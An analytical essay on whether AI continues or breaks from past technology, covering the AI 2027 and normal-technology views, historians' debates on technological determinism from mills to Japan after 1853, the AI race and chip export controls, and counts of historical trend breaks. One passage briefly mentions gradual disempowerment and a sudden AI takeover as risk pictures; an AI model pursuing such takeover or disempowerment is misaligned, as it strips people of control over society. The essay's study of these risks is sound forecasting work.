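# Is AI Unprecedented or More of the Same? Judging and Combining Continuity and Discontinuity Arguments about AI Risk

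## What the two framings claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms ranging from lost jobs and accidents to systems that nobody can control. Arguments about how likely and how severe these harms are nearly always rely on a judgement about history. People who hold the *continuity framing* think they can infer AI's effects from earlier technologies and from existing economic and political forces. People who hold the *discontinuity framing* think AI has unprecedented properties that will make its effects depart from historical patterns. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to this disagreement.

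Neither framing is inherently optimistic. Thompson's list of what is normal for a powerful technology includes speculative bubbles, monopolies, workers who lose their jobs before new ones appear, and years of dangerous use before regulation catches up, as in American coal mining and meatpacking. Someone who expects AI to follow that record therefore has many reasons to worry. The discontinuity framing attracts both people who expect abundance and people who expect extinction.

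### Two texts of April 2025

The best-known statements of the two views appeared about two weeks apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with dated events in which a fictional American company uses its AI systems to do AI research. The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task. The authors expected superhuman AI to change the world more over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did, though 2027 was only their most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

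*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, classed AI with electricity and the internet. They expected AI to have very large effects that would take decades to arrive. They also meant "normal" as a recommendation. They argued that people can and should stay in control of AI as they do of other tools, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be ordinary.

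Their case for slowness rests on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use, including the changes that users and organisations make to benefit from it. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, a developer can finish a new language model, and another company can build a legal research tool on it, without any law firm having changed its way of working. Diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool and adapt their work to it.

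In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It defines *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until such a system exists, but that it will not if somebody builds and deploys one within the next decade. Both sides therefore accept that there may be two *regimes*, meaning periods in which different causal patterns hold, but they disagree about whether the second is near. They also disagree about how strong AGI could be built. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory can produce it on its own, because the system would need a long feedback loop with the real world.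 The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI has taken over AI research.

The dispute has kept roughly this form since. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. They were asked, in effect, for the chance that AI research runs away and yields systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate is a substantial chance of a sharp break within about two years, and Patel reports that the two agreed on much more than expected.

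### Four questions in one word

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing all these people on a single scale from slow to fast. They write that the two texts rest on different accounts of what causes what, so anyone who picks a point halfway between them risks self-contradiction. The words "continuous" and "discontinuous" add to the confusion because they are used for at least four separate questions, about path, speed, precedent and cause. In the joint statement, for example, the *AI 2027* team calls progress "continuous", though they are supposed to be the ones predicting a sharp break.

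The question about *path* is whether a quantity leaves its earlier trend. A *trend break* is progress on a measured quantity far ahead of what its earlier trend predicted, and researchers often state its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a vehicle's top speed has risen by 2 km/h a year and the next model is 40 km/h faster, the jump equals twenty years of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research project AI Impacts, separately treats cases where a quantity rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of one brand on the first day of production. Any such start counts as infinitely many years of progress by this measure, and such starts happen all the time. Much excitement about AI "firsts" is about starts of this kind, in which a system completes a task for the first time but the underlying ability may have been improving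 steadily for years.

A quantity can also depart from its trend gradually, without a sudden jump. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. For 2027, it projects faster growth than those trends imply, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Capability doesn't jump on any particular day in this scenario, but by the end of 2027 it is far above the old trend.

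*Speed* is a separate matter, because a quantity can stay on its trend and still grow faster than people can respond. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* team's organisation, cites an early March 2020 essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, which described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the exponential curve of cases, while "base-raters" pointed out that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. Pandemics had happened before and case counts were following a familiar kind of curve, so the danger came from how quickly cases doubled, not from a break in trend or a lack of precedent. The AI Futures Project admits that one could cite other scares as counterexamples, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and Cowen himself noted that base rates often beat expert opinion.

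Another question, that of *precedent*, is whether AI has a property that prevents us from inferring its future from the past. To get a base rate, a forecaster picks a *reference class*, or set of past cases, much as an insurer prices a car policy from past accidents. If AI had a property that no past case shares, the class would be empty. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, which Thompson illustrates by contrast with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

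The two camps agree more than their labels suggest about the limits of past experience as a guide to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use earlier technologies to reason about the pace of adoption, but they deny that any useful reference class exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *AI 2027* compares forecasting superhuman AI to forecasting a third world war, but with even less past experience to draw on. The camps disagree about how to respond to this lack of precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities and prefer resilience policies, which help a society absorb whatever shock comes. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters of nuclear war face much the same difficulty and still have to use their best judgement.

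Historians have argued longest about *cause*, that is, whether the machine's properties or people's interests determine the outcome. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) asks how far, and by what means, a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms. *Technological determinism* is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic, strongly shapes society, or both. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which society has some influence in return but technical momentum has more.

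The *social construction of technology* is the view, opposed to determinism, that social groups and their interests decide what form a technology takes and what it comes to mean. As examples from AI, Jedlička notes that Elon Musk and the company xAI have promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in keeping with state rules on content. The underlying techniques do not require either behaviour. *Political economy* is a related field that studies how ownership, markets, states and power shape who gains and who loses. A political economist would ask who owns the data centres and who can afford to train a model.

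### Capabilities and social effects

Each of the four questions has two versions, one about capabilities (what AI systems can do) and one about social effects, and the answers need not match. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026. Introducing the lecture in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said it was evident that we are in the early stages of the "singularity" and pointed to AI systems working at the frontier of science, which is evidence about capabilities. The audience of bankers and economists was meant to expect rapid change in the world, but that is a claim about social effects and needs further support.

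Forecasting records give some reason to separate technical predictions about AI from social ones. Kokotajlo published an AI scenario in 2021. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social predictions mostly wrong in direction, and they add that Kokotajlo conceded the point. The scenario also foresaw sweeping American controls on chip exports, a political event, which weakens the contrast somewhat, and it is only one document by one forecaster. Still, predicting AI's technical progress well does not show that someone can predict how people will use it.

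Other writers have started to separate the questions. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the belief in coming superintelligence into three claims, about self-improvement, superhuman systems and social transformation, and observes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A reader can accept the direction but doubt the speed. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would replace "Which is it?" with "Where are we on both curves?" and proposes five tests for a change of regime. One test is whether simple scaling models keep predicting performance; as long as they do, AI remains in the ordinary regime. Another is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or buckle within months. The scaling test is weaker than it looks, because a trend that holds until the end of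 2026 fits both framings. *AI 2027* itself relies on steady trends up to that point.

### Four positions

Two more authors show how freely the answers can be combined. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, held that technology advances in a fixed order and without leaps, and that it strongly influences how a society organises its work. Jedlička, by contrast, thinks society may change abruptly before the technology does. This would be a "social singularity", which people bring about by acting on their expectation of superhuman AI. A bank run works similarly, since depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

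Jedlička addresses *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over society through many small, individually ordinary handovers to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) contrasts this with the older picture of a sudden takeover. Jedlička gives mechanisms and historical analogies for the social break but does not estimate its probability.

| Position | Main cause | Capabilities | Social effects | What the past can tell us |
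|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbroner | Machines, within limits that society sets | Smooth path in a fixed order | New kinds of workforce and management | The broad sequence of technologies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and institutions | Possibly fast | Gradual, over decades | A good deal, short of strong AGI |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI's own abilities, once it does AI research | Smooth but extremely fast | Larger than the Industrial Revolution, within a decade | Little once AI speeds up its own development |
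| Jedlička | Expectations, conflict and institutions | Open: society may speed them up, redirect them or stop them | Possibly abrupt, before the technology arrives | Patterns of resistance, but no exact model |

Knowing what someone thinks drives social change tells you little about how fast they expect it to happen. Narayanan, Kapoor and Jedlička all reject technological determinism, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adjust slowly, while Jedlička sees upheaval as possible. Heilbroner and *AI 2027* both give machines a leading role and describe a smooth path, but Heilbroner thought scientists could sketch the technology of fifty years ahead, while *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much less certain beyond about twenty months.

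### Smooth and still too steep

The most common mistake is to assume that continuous change will leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI development would probably be automated gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed and added that its own model has no discontinuities either. It pointed out that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, since moving a millimetre hardly changes the height, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it."

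*AI 2027* gives a numerical example of such a slope. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has been halving every year under ordinary human research. If automation makes research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. Diminishing returns and physical limits would end this trend. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten more years, automated researchers would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

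Suppose a regulator needs two years to write a rule. At the old pace, the cost falls to a quarter in that time. At the new pace, a graph of the cost would still show no gap, but the cost falls to between 1/32 and 1/1,024 in at most about five weeks, when the regulator still has nearly 23 months of drafting to do.

The factor of 100 is only an illustration. The fictional company in the scenario works at 1.5 times the normal pace in early 2026 and at three times in January 2027. Even a factor of three, if it held, would halve the cost six times in the regulator's two years, to 1/64 of where it started.

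The comparison shows that a smooth rise need not be safe. It leaves open whether AI capabilities are rising that steeply, and whether a steep rise in capabilities produces a steep rise in social effects. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it does. They argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on deployment lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. The AI Futures Project replies that a few actors matter most (AI companies, governments and the military), that they will adopt AI quickly, and that a superintelligent system could then help remove the remaining obstacles. The main disagreement is therefore about how capabilities cause social effects, which the shape of a capability curve cannot settle.

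That is a reason to start with the cause when weighing any forecast about AI, because the cause determines which past cases count as similar. If the machine's abilities drive the outcome, the forecaster should look at other powerful machines. If rivalry between firms or states drives it, arms races and railway booms may be closer comparisons. These cases provide base rates, such as how often technologies broke their trends and how long they took to spread. The forecaster should establish those rates before testing the particular argument that AI will or won't be an exception.

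Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about half-and-half positions applies when combining the results. A forecaster can respect it by making a separate forecast for each regime, on that regime's own assumptions, and then weighting the forecasts by how probable each regime seems. The last step is to score the predictions as their dates come up and adjust the weights. This requires measurements that would differ between the regimes early on, and the two teams wrote in their joint statement that they were working on some together.

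## Decide what drives the change: machines, interests or competition

Arguments about AI usually contain a theory of what causes change, though it is often unstated. In "AI will eliminate junior lawyers", the cause is the machine; in "Law firms are using AI to cut their wage bills", it is the employer; and in "If we stop, China won't", it is a rivalry that no single participant controls. Historians have argued over explanations like these for well over a century, mostly using the examples of mills, stirrups and bicycles, and their disputes show what sort of evidence can support each one.

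### Marx's mills

In 1847 Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society its feudal lords and the steam-mill its industrial capitalists. Heilbroner found two claims in that sentence that need separate evidence. One is that technology advances in a set order, so steam-mills had to come after hand-mills. The other is that each stage of technology forces a particular kind of society on the people who use it.

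He gave three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a set order. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests they are all working at the same frontier of knowledge. Technology also rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, its general direction has seemed predictable decades ahead.

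Heilbroner admitted that this fell short of proof. People who invent the same thing at about the same time share customers and governments as well as a stock of knowledge, so their timing may reflect demand. He wrote that most advances look gradual "particularly in retrospect", but dead ends are also easy to overlook in retrospect. He also conceded that some past predictions had been ludicrous.

His explanation of why technologies should develop in a certain order is more persuasive than the evidence that they do. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a steam engine that does useful work needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Charles Babbage designed a calculating machine that the workshops of his day could not support. Other industries also have to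 adapt their products to a new machine, which they can do only after accumulating capital and specialised skill over a long time. These constraints explain why a technology can't come early, but they don't show that somebody will build it as soon as it becomes possible.

On the second claim, Heilbroner defended Marx only inside the workplace. Craftsmen in a hand-mill economy could work at home or in a small shop, at hours that varied with the season. A steam-driven factory needed semi-skilled workers at one site, on a strict timetable, under managers. Heilbroner found much less support for the claim outside the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but ran factories that looked capitalist, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" rather than "industrial capitalist". Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters,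 which counts against engineers' claim that the typewriter brought women into offices.

Societies also influenced which machines and methods were adopted. Slave labour tended to discourage the use of machinery, while expensive labour tended to encourage it. Inventors introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system didn't become established in either country because governments took no interest and there was little market incentive. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and wages were high.

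Heilbroner therefore retreated to what William James had called "soft determinism". He was confident that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. He also limited the theory to one historical period, in which markets had freed technical change and public control of it was still rudimentary. *No True Scotland*, a post on the blog criticalmaas, quotes a later essay in which he said an "economic force field" made technical change easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. He was now attributing to the market much of the influence that Marx's sentence had attributed to the mill.

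### The stirrup

In 1962 the medievalist Lynn White Jr. made the much bolder claim that the stirrup led to feudalism. In a passage reprinted by the newsletter Tedium (2022), White wrote that a rider with stirrups no longer delivered the blow with his own arm. He guided the lance and the horse supplied the force, which made mounted shock combat possible "immediately, without preparatory steps". Warhorses and armour were expensive, so Frankish rulers granted land to men who would fight on horseback, and White argued that this bargain grew into feudalism.

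White argued that the stirrup led to the charge, the charge to costly cavalry, and cavalry to a social order based on land. An open textbook chapter, *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, recounts that Peter Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism" early on, but the thesis survived until 1970, when D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach each published extensive evidence against it from primary sources. Gans (2002), also titled *The great stirrup controversy*, concludes that stirrups did not bring about feudalism and were a convenience for shock combat, not a necessity. White's argument therefore failed at its first step, the technical claim that the charge depended on the stirrup, which might have seemed the safest.

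Many arguments about AI likewise move step by step from a new capability to a new social order. White's mistake suggests checking whether people could already take the next step without the new device, and whether people elsewhere had the device but did not take that step. For example, Chinese and steppe horsemen used stirrups centuries before the Franks but did not become feudal lords of the Frankish kind.

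### How the bicycle got its shape

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) makes the best-known case for the opposite view. Pinch and Bijker borrowed a rule from sociologists of science, who explain accepted and rejected theories by the same kinds of cause. A historian who applies this rule to machines must give a social explanation for both winning and losing designs, and can't explain the winner by saying that it worked or the losers by saying that people were foolish.

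Pinch and Bijker began by laying out all the competing designs, including those that led nowhere. Around 1880 the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel. Its rivals included the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885). Manufacturers sold some of these rivals commercially, though they appear as amusing aberrations in a history that runs in a straight line to the modern bicycle. Lawson's Bicyclette, which has an important place in that history, was a commercial failure.

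The next step is to find the groups for whom the machine meant something, whether or not they were customers. Pinch and Bijker include "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. They also treat women as a separate group, because custom kept women off the Ordinary. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church.

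A design feature becomes a problem only when some group has trouble with it, and different groups have trouble with different features. As Rosen summarises in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the high wheel was dangerous for women and elderly men but part of the appeal for riders who wanted a "macho machine". The bicycle was in effect a different machine for each group, and engineers could not settle which was better until people agreed on what a bicycle was for.

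The argument ends in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups stop seeing a problem. Sometimes advertising is enough, if it persuades people that a machine is now safe. *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on their work, describes how the air tyre came to be accepted in another way. John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, since it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Then it proved faster, and they did care about speed. According to Rosen, it took nineteen years for low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres to become features everyone took for granted.

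The bicycle case is a good answer to Heilbroner's smooth profile of progress, because it shows how competition between rival designs can look like steady progress in hindsight. It is weaker evidence that machines don't matter. Racing cyclists chose speed as the test, but they had no say in whether air tyres were faster. The case also concerns which bicycle people would ride, and offers little evidence on whether an industrial society would end up with some cheap personal vehicle.

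The approach also leaves out power. A historian who lists the groups around a machine can easily miss people nobody consulted. *The Social Construction of Technology*, an article sympathetic to the approach, recommends adding ideas from organisational sociology and political economy, because some groups have far more influence over a design than others. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have made that point central to the economics of AI.

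Even so, most specialists have sided with Pinch and Bijker on the main point. Smith reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technology generally find it to be a social product, which democracies can control.

### Bridges, boulevards and power grids

Some writers accept that people shape technology and add that technology then shapes people. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner gave the example of Long Island's overpasses. About two hundred of them hang unusually low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, chose that height to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers relied on buses, so the bridges would have kept them away from the beaches without any law excluding them.

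The evidence about Moses's motive is weak. Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* that scholars pass on and adapt persuasive stories like this one until they are treated almost as doctrine. Parkway rules of the time generally barred buses and trucks anyway, so Moses hardly needed the bridges. Still, a low bridge stops a bus whatever its builder intended, and there are better examples. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe mentioned the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots quickly.

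Winner also argued that some technologies favour one kind of politics however people design the details. In Dafoe's summary, nuclear power needs central development and armed protection, while wind and solar power suit local control. Both ideas apply to AI. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic resembles a low bridge, since another developer can build a chatbot that discusses it. The need for enormous data centres is closer to the nuclear power example, but only while the best models require them.

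The historian Thomas Hughes argued that a technological system is easy to redirect while it is young and becomes harder to change as money, skills and habits accumulate around it. He called this *technological momentum*. American cities spread out to suit the car, for example, and planners who now want dense, walkable streets have to work against the existing layout. A system whose early years were full of choices can therefore seem to run itself when someone studies it fifty years later.

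Dafoe thinks people overuse this idea. For example, they say electric cars could have won a century ago with more investment, although the costs were probably against them. He gives a similar account of neural networks, the technique behind current AI. The main ideas came long before computers were cheap enough for them to work. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could have experimented with neural networks, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later than it did. This extends Heilbroner's argument about iron cylinders by adding a latest likely date.

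### Dafoe's reconciliation

Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, first published his theory in 2015. He had wanted to explain long-term patterns in history, such as the steady growth in the speed of transport and the height of buildings. His teachers at Cornell told him that this was technological determinism, a position nobody serious held. Dafoe replied that critics had put one label on a family of claims, some much easier to defend than others.

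| Claim | Past example | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology develops by its own logic, and people serve it | Lewis Mumford's "Machine", with humans as cogs | "Nobody can stop AI" |
| Designers build political aims into technology | The Paris boulevards | A state's rules on what chatbots may discuss |
| Systems gather momentum | Cities spread out for cars | Power plants and careers committed to one way of building AI |
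| Technology brings a stream of surprises | The web, whose inventor expected it to bring more harmony | Uses that no developer planned |
| Competition weeds out groups that refuse useful technology | Japan after 1853 | "If we don't build it, a rival will" |

The claim that machines drive the change has the worst reputation of the three, because it treats an abstraction as if it had a will. Dafoe's main contribution was to show how competition could produce the patterns that made this claim tempting.

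Dafoe starts by observing that scholars who work close up, with letters, interviews and workshop records, nearly always conclude that individuals and ideas made the difference, while those who compare centuries nearly always find patterns that no individual chose. He compares them to scientists who study waves. One group has shown that wind ripples the water, and another that thrown rocks do. A third researcher travels the world and reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be right to ask how the Moon could do this, but wrong to dismiss the finding just because nobody has explained it yet.

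Dafoe attributes the historical tides to competition between states and between firms. Opponents of determinism liked to say that a technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, an image that comes from White himself. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

When a new technology appears, every group is free to ignore it. But once one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours can either copy it or keep their old ways and gradually lose land, trade or people to the adopter. Eventually the surviving societies all use the technology, even if most would have preferred a world without it. Local preferences still decide a great deal, but only among ways of living that are economically viable and can survive a war. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above both local preferences and competition, since a society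 can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its soil.

The strength of this mechanism depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies growing at 1% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. Its economy will take about 35 years to become twice as large as the other's, so the country that held back has a generation to reconsider. If the technology raised growth to 21%, the same gap would open in less than four years.

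Any one archive records few wars or bankruptcies, which helps explain why close studies miss competitive pressure. Ministers and managers also anticipate defeat and act early, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid learning from a crash that it fails. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection*. The idea is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a minister who responds to a real threat leaves much the same records as one who merely believes in it.

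In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas warns that arguments from competition easily fall into survivorship bias, since we know most about the societies that lasted and the objects that didn't rot. In the second century, for example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. The essay also lists peoples without central bureaucracies who prospered beside empires or outlived them. Smooth trends can mislead too, because people sometimes plan them. Dafoe cites Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a pattern that individual wills can't explain. But chip companies published joint roadmaps and planned their work to meet them, so part of that regularity came from human agreement.

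### Japan after 1853

Dafoe chose Japan as his test because it deliberately went against what military competition rewards. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century, the samurai stood at the top of society and the government brought gunmaking under central control. Licensed gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says that Japan eventually lost the technology, but Japanese weapons did fall far behind European ones.

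In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with American steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags for signalling surrender, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and the new government set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques. By the 1940s Japan was fighting Britain and the United States for control of Asia.

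Japan's case shows that abstention can last when no rival is able to gain by defecting. One government controlled the country's gunsmiths, so no domestic rival could gain that way. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, added that the sea kept foreign rivals away, and that a kingdom on the Asian steppe would never have been as free to abstain. Once steamships could cross that sea, the shoguns could not impose the same restraint on the United States Navy.

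A comparison with China complicates this account. Western navies had been attacking China since the Opium War of 1839–42, more than a decade before Perry, but fundamental economic change came there about thirty years later than in Japan. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, point out that states under threat are expected to build up their strength, and ask why Meiji Japan modernised its government while Qing China failed to. They look for the answer in what the two countries' elites believed.

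A defender of Dafoe can fairly reply that China lost wars and territory because of the delay, which is the other outcome his mechanism allows. But a theory that is consistent with both adoption and decline rules out little. It would be false if a society lived beside stronger rivals for a long time without adopting their technology and lost nothing.

Pressure alone did not give Japan the ability to respond. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) assembled data on trade and technical writing in the late nineteenth century and found that only countries and colonies where people could read technical knowledge in their own language shifted towards the industries of the Industrial Revolution. Japan shifted only after its government had codified a vast amount of this knowledge in Japanese.

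Japanese officials also had choices about which techniques to adopt. Wittner studied the Meiji government's iron and silk industries and found that officials favoured techniques that seemed to bring Western "civilization" with them and suited their political agendas, rather than simply those that made most economic sense. Foreign guns therefore explain why Japan industrialised at all, state capacity helps explain why it succeeded where China did not, and culture and politics explain why it bought particular equipment. A forecaster in 1853 who understood only the guns could have predicted the end of Japan's isolation but little of what came next.

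### Technologies that societies held back

If competition is the driver, restraint should be common where a technology offers little advantage and rare where it offers a lot. A few cases fit this pattern. The United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain and France built Concorde and flew it until 2003. The Americans lost almost nothing, because slower, larger jets carried passengers far more cheaply. Interchangeable parts offered a much greater advantage. Britain had let the system lapse, but in the 1850s, after American manufacturers had shown what it could do, the British government bought American machine tools for its rifle factory at Enfield.

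Biological weapons are a harder case. The United States renounced them in 1969 and most major powers signed a ban in 1972, but coordination failed because the Soviet Union signed and then ran a huge secret programme. The United States still kept to its renunciation and did not suffer for it, since it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to control in battle. So a treaty may last even when cheating cannot be detected, if cheating brings little benefit.

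Nuclear power counts somewhat against the theory. Germany has many trade competitors, yet it closed its last reactors in 2023 after decades of public opposition. Whatever the closures cost, competition did not force Germany to reverse them immediately. A rich country can afford an expensive preference for a long time, so a forecast that competition will "eventually" force a change is weak.

The atomic bomb shows that people may race to build a technology even when their rival isn't racing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and hinting at German interest. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) retells the story. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before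 Germany did, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Dafoe's mechanism worked here through a largely mistaken belief about competition.

Societies can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Much AI safety research is based on the same hope, that a little extra effort will bring the protection sooner. Dafoe supports the idea but doubts that it is easy, because the planner has to find two workable routes, when the market already pays well for knowing even one, and foresee where each leads.

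### The AI race

Before accepting that AI is inevitable, a reader can ask at what scale the claim applies, who would lose by holding back and how soon, and whether the parties could hold back together. These questions apply, for example, to the common argument that American laboratories must not slow down because Chinese laboratories would overtake them.

The argument from competition often changes scale halfway through. Competition gives good grounds for expecting that some company in some country will keep building more capable AI over the coming decades. People then infer that a particular company has to release a particular model this year, with whatever safety tests it can fit in. The history doesn't support that step, since Perry's cannon didn't determine which silk machinery Meiji officials bought. An executive who says "somebody will build it anyway" may be right and still be free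 to decide how the company builds it.

The consequences of refusing AI also differ by level. A worker or school that refuses to use it may suffer while the technology spreads anyway, as the Luddites found with textile machines. A company that stops training new models would probably lose customers and staff within months. A state would lose something only if AI gives its rivals a real economic or military advantage, and the size of that advantage is the point of dispute between the continuity and discontinuity framings. A state that waits a year gives up little if AI diffuses over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but that year might be decisive if AI research speeds itself up.

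American export controls on chips show how much depends on timing. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow the progress of its military and laboratories. Chinese laboratories have continued to compete despite the controls. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to measure the gap between the two countries.

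Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory is nine months of ordinary research ahead and stops to do safety work. A rival working at the normal pace catches up in nine months. If a chip shortage halves the rival's pace, catching up takes eighteen months. If AI systems then triple the speed of the rival's research, it takes six months, or three without the shortage. Chip controls can therefore give the laboratory more time for safety work, but self-accelerating research could quickly shorten that time. Both forecasters in Patel's debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil, thought runaway AI research before 2029 a serious possibility, so neither could safely count on having the full nine months.

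Controls may also increase the pressure they are supposed to relieve. A country that learns it depends on a rival's chips has the same reason Japan had in 1853 to build its own industry. The findings of Juhász and colleagues suggest that its success might depend on how much of the necessary knowledge is written down and available. Researchers have published a great deal of AI knowledge in papers and code, but much of the skill of making advanced chips stays inside a few firms. Chinese laboratories should therefore find it easier to copy methods than to replace hardware, though we can't use an analogy with nineteenth-century manuals to predict when they will do either.

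It also matters whether people are responding to the race itself or to talk about it. Technology and Society finds that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to the scientists who build it, describes it as in some way out of control, while scholars of technology mostly reject that picture. The article suggests that warnings about AI may work as Einstein's letter did, with the people closest to a technology helping to start a race by describing the danger. Dotson (2015) studied how citizens come to believe that a technology is unavoidable and how that belief affects democratic choice. Anyone who cites a rival's progress as a reason for speed should therefore have evidence of what the rival is doing. The Americans of 1939 had little such evidence, though Germany had at least stopped selling uranium.

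The least settled part of the argument is whether the two countries could slow down together. Chip controls don't test this, because one side imposes them and keeps building. A joint limit would require the two governments to agree on what to stop and then check each other's compliance, and the ban on biological weapons never included such checks. Checking would be easier for AI in some ways, because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre large enough to train a leading model uses so much electricity that it is hard to conceal. But better training methods are easy to conceal, and each one reduces the number of chips a country would need to cheat.

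## Measure how often technologies break their trend

A count across many technologies is a better starting point for judging whether AI will jump suddenly than a single example. People who expect a jump often cite the atomic bomb, while people who doubt it cite computer chips, which improved steadily for decades. The most thorough count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project expanded until 2020 to get a baseline for AI.

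The researchers collected inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, such as the cotton gin and penicillin. For each one they found a measure with a historical record, estimated how fast it had been improving, and calculated how early the new advance arrived:

$$\text{break in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

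In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the break is 95 years. Where growth had been exponential, they compared ratios instead. If a measure had been doubling every ten years, an eightfold rise counts as thirty years of progress.

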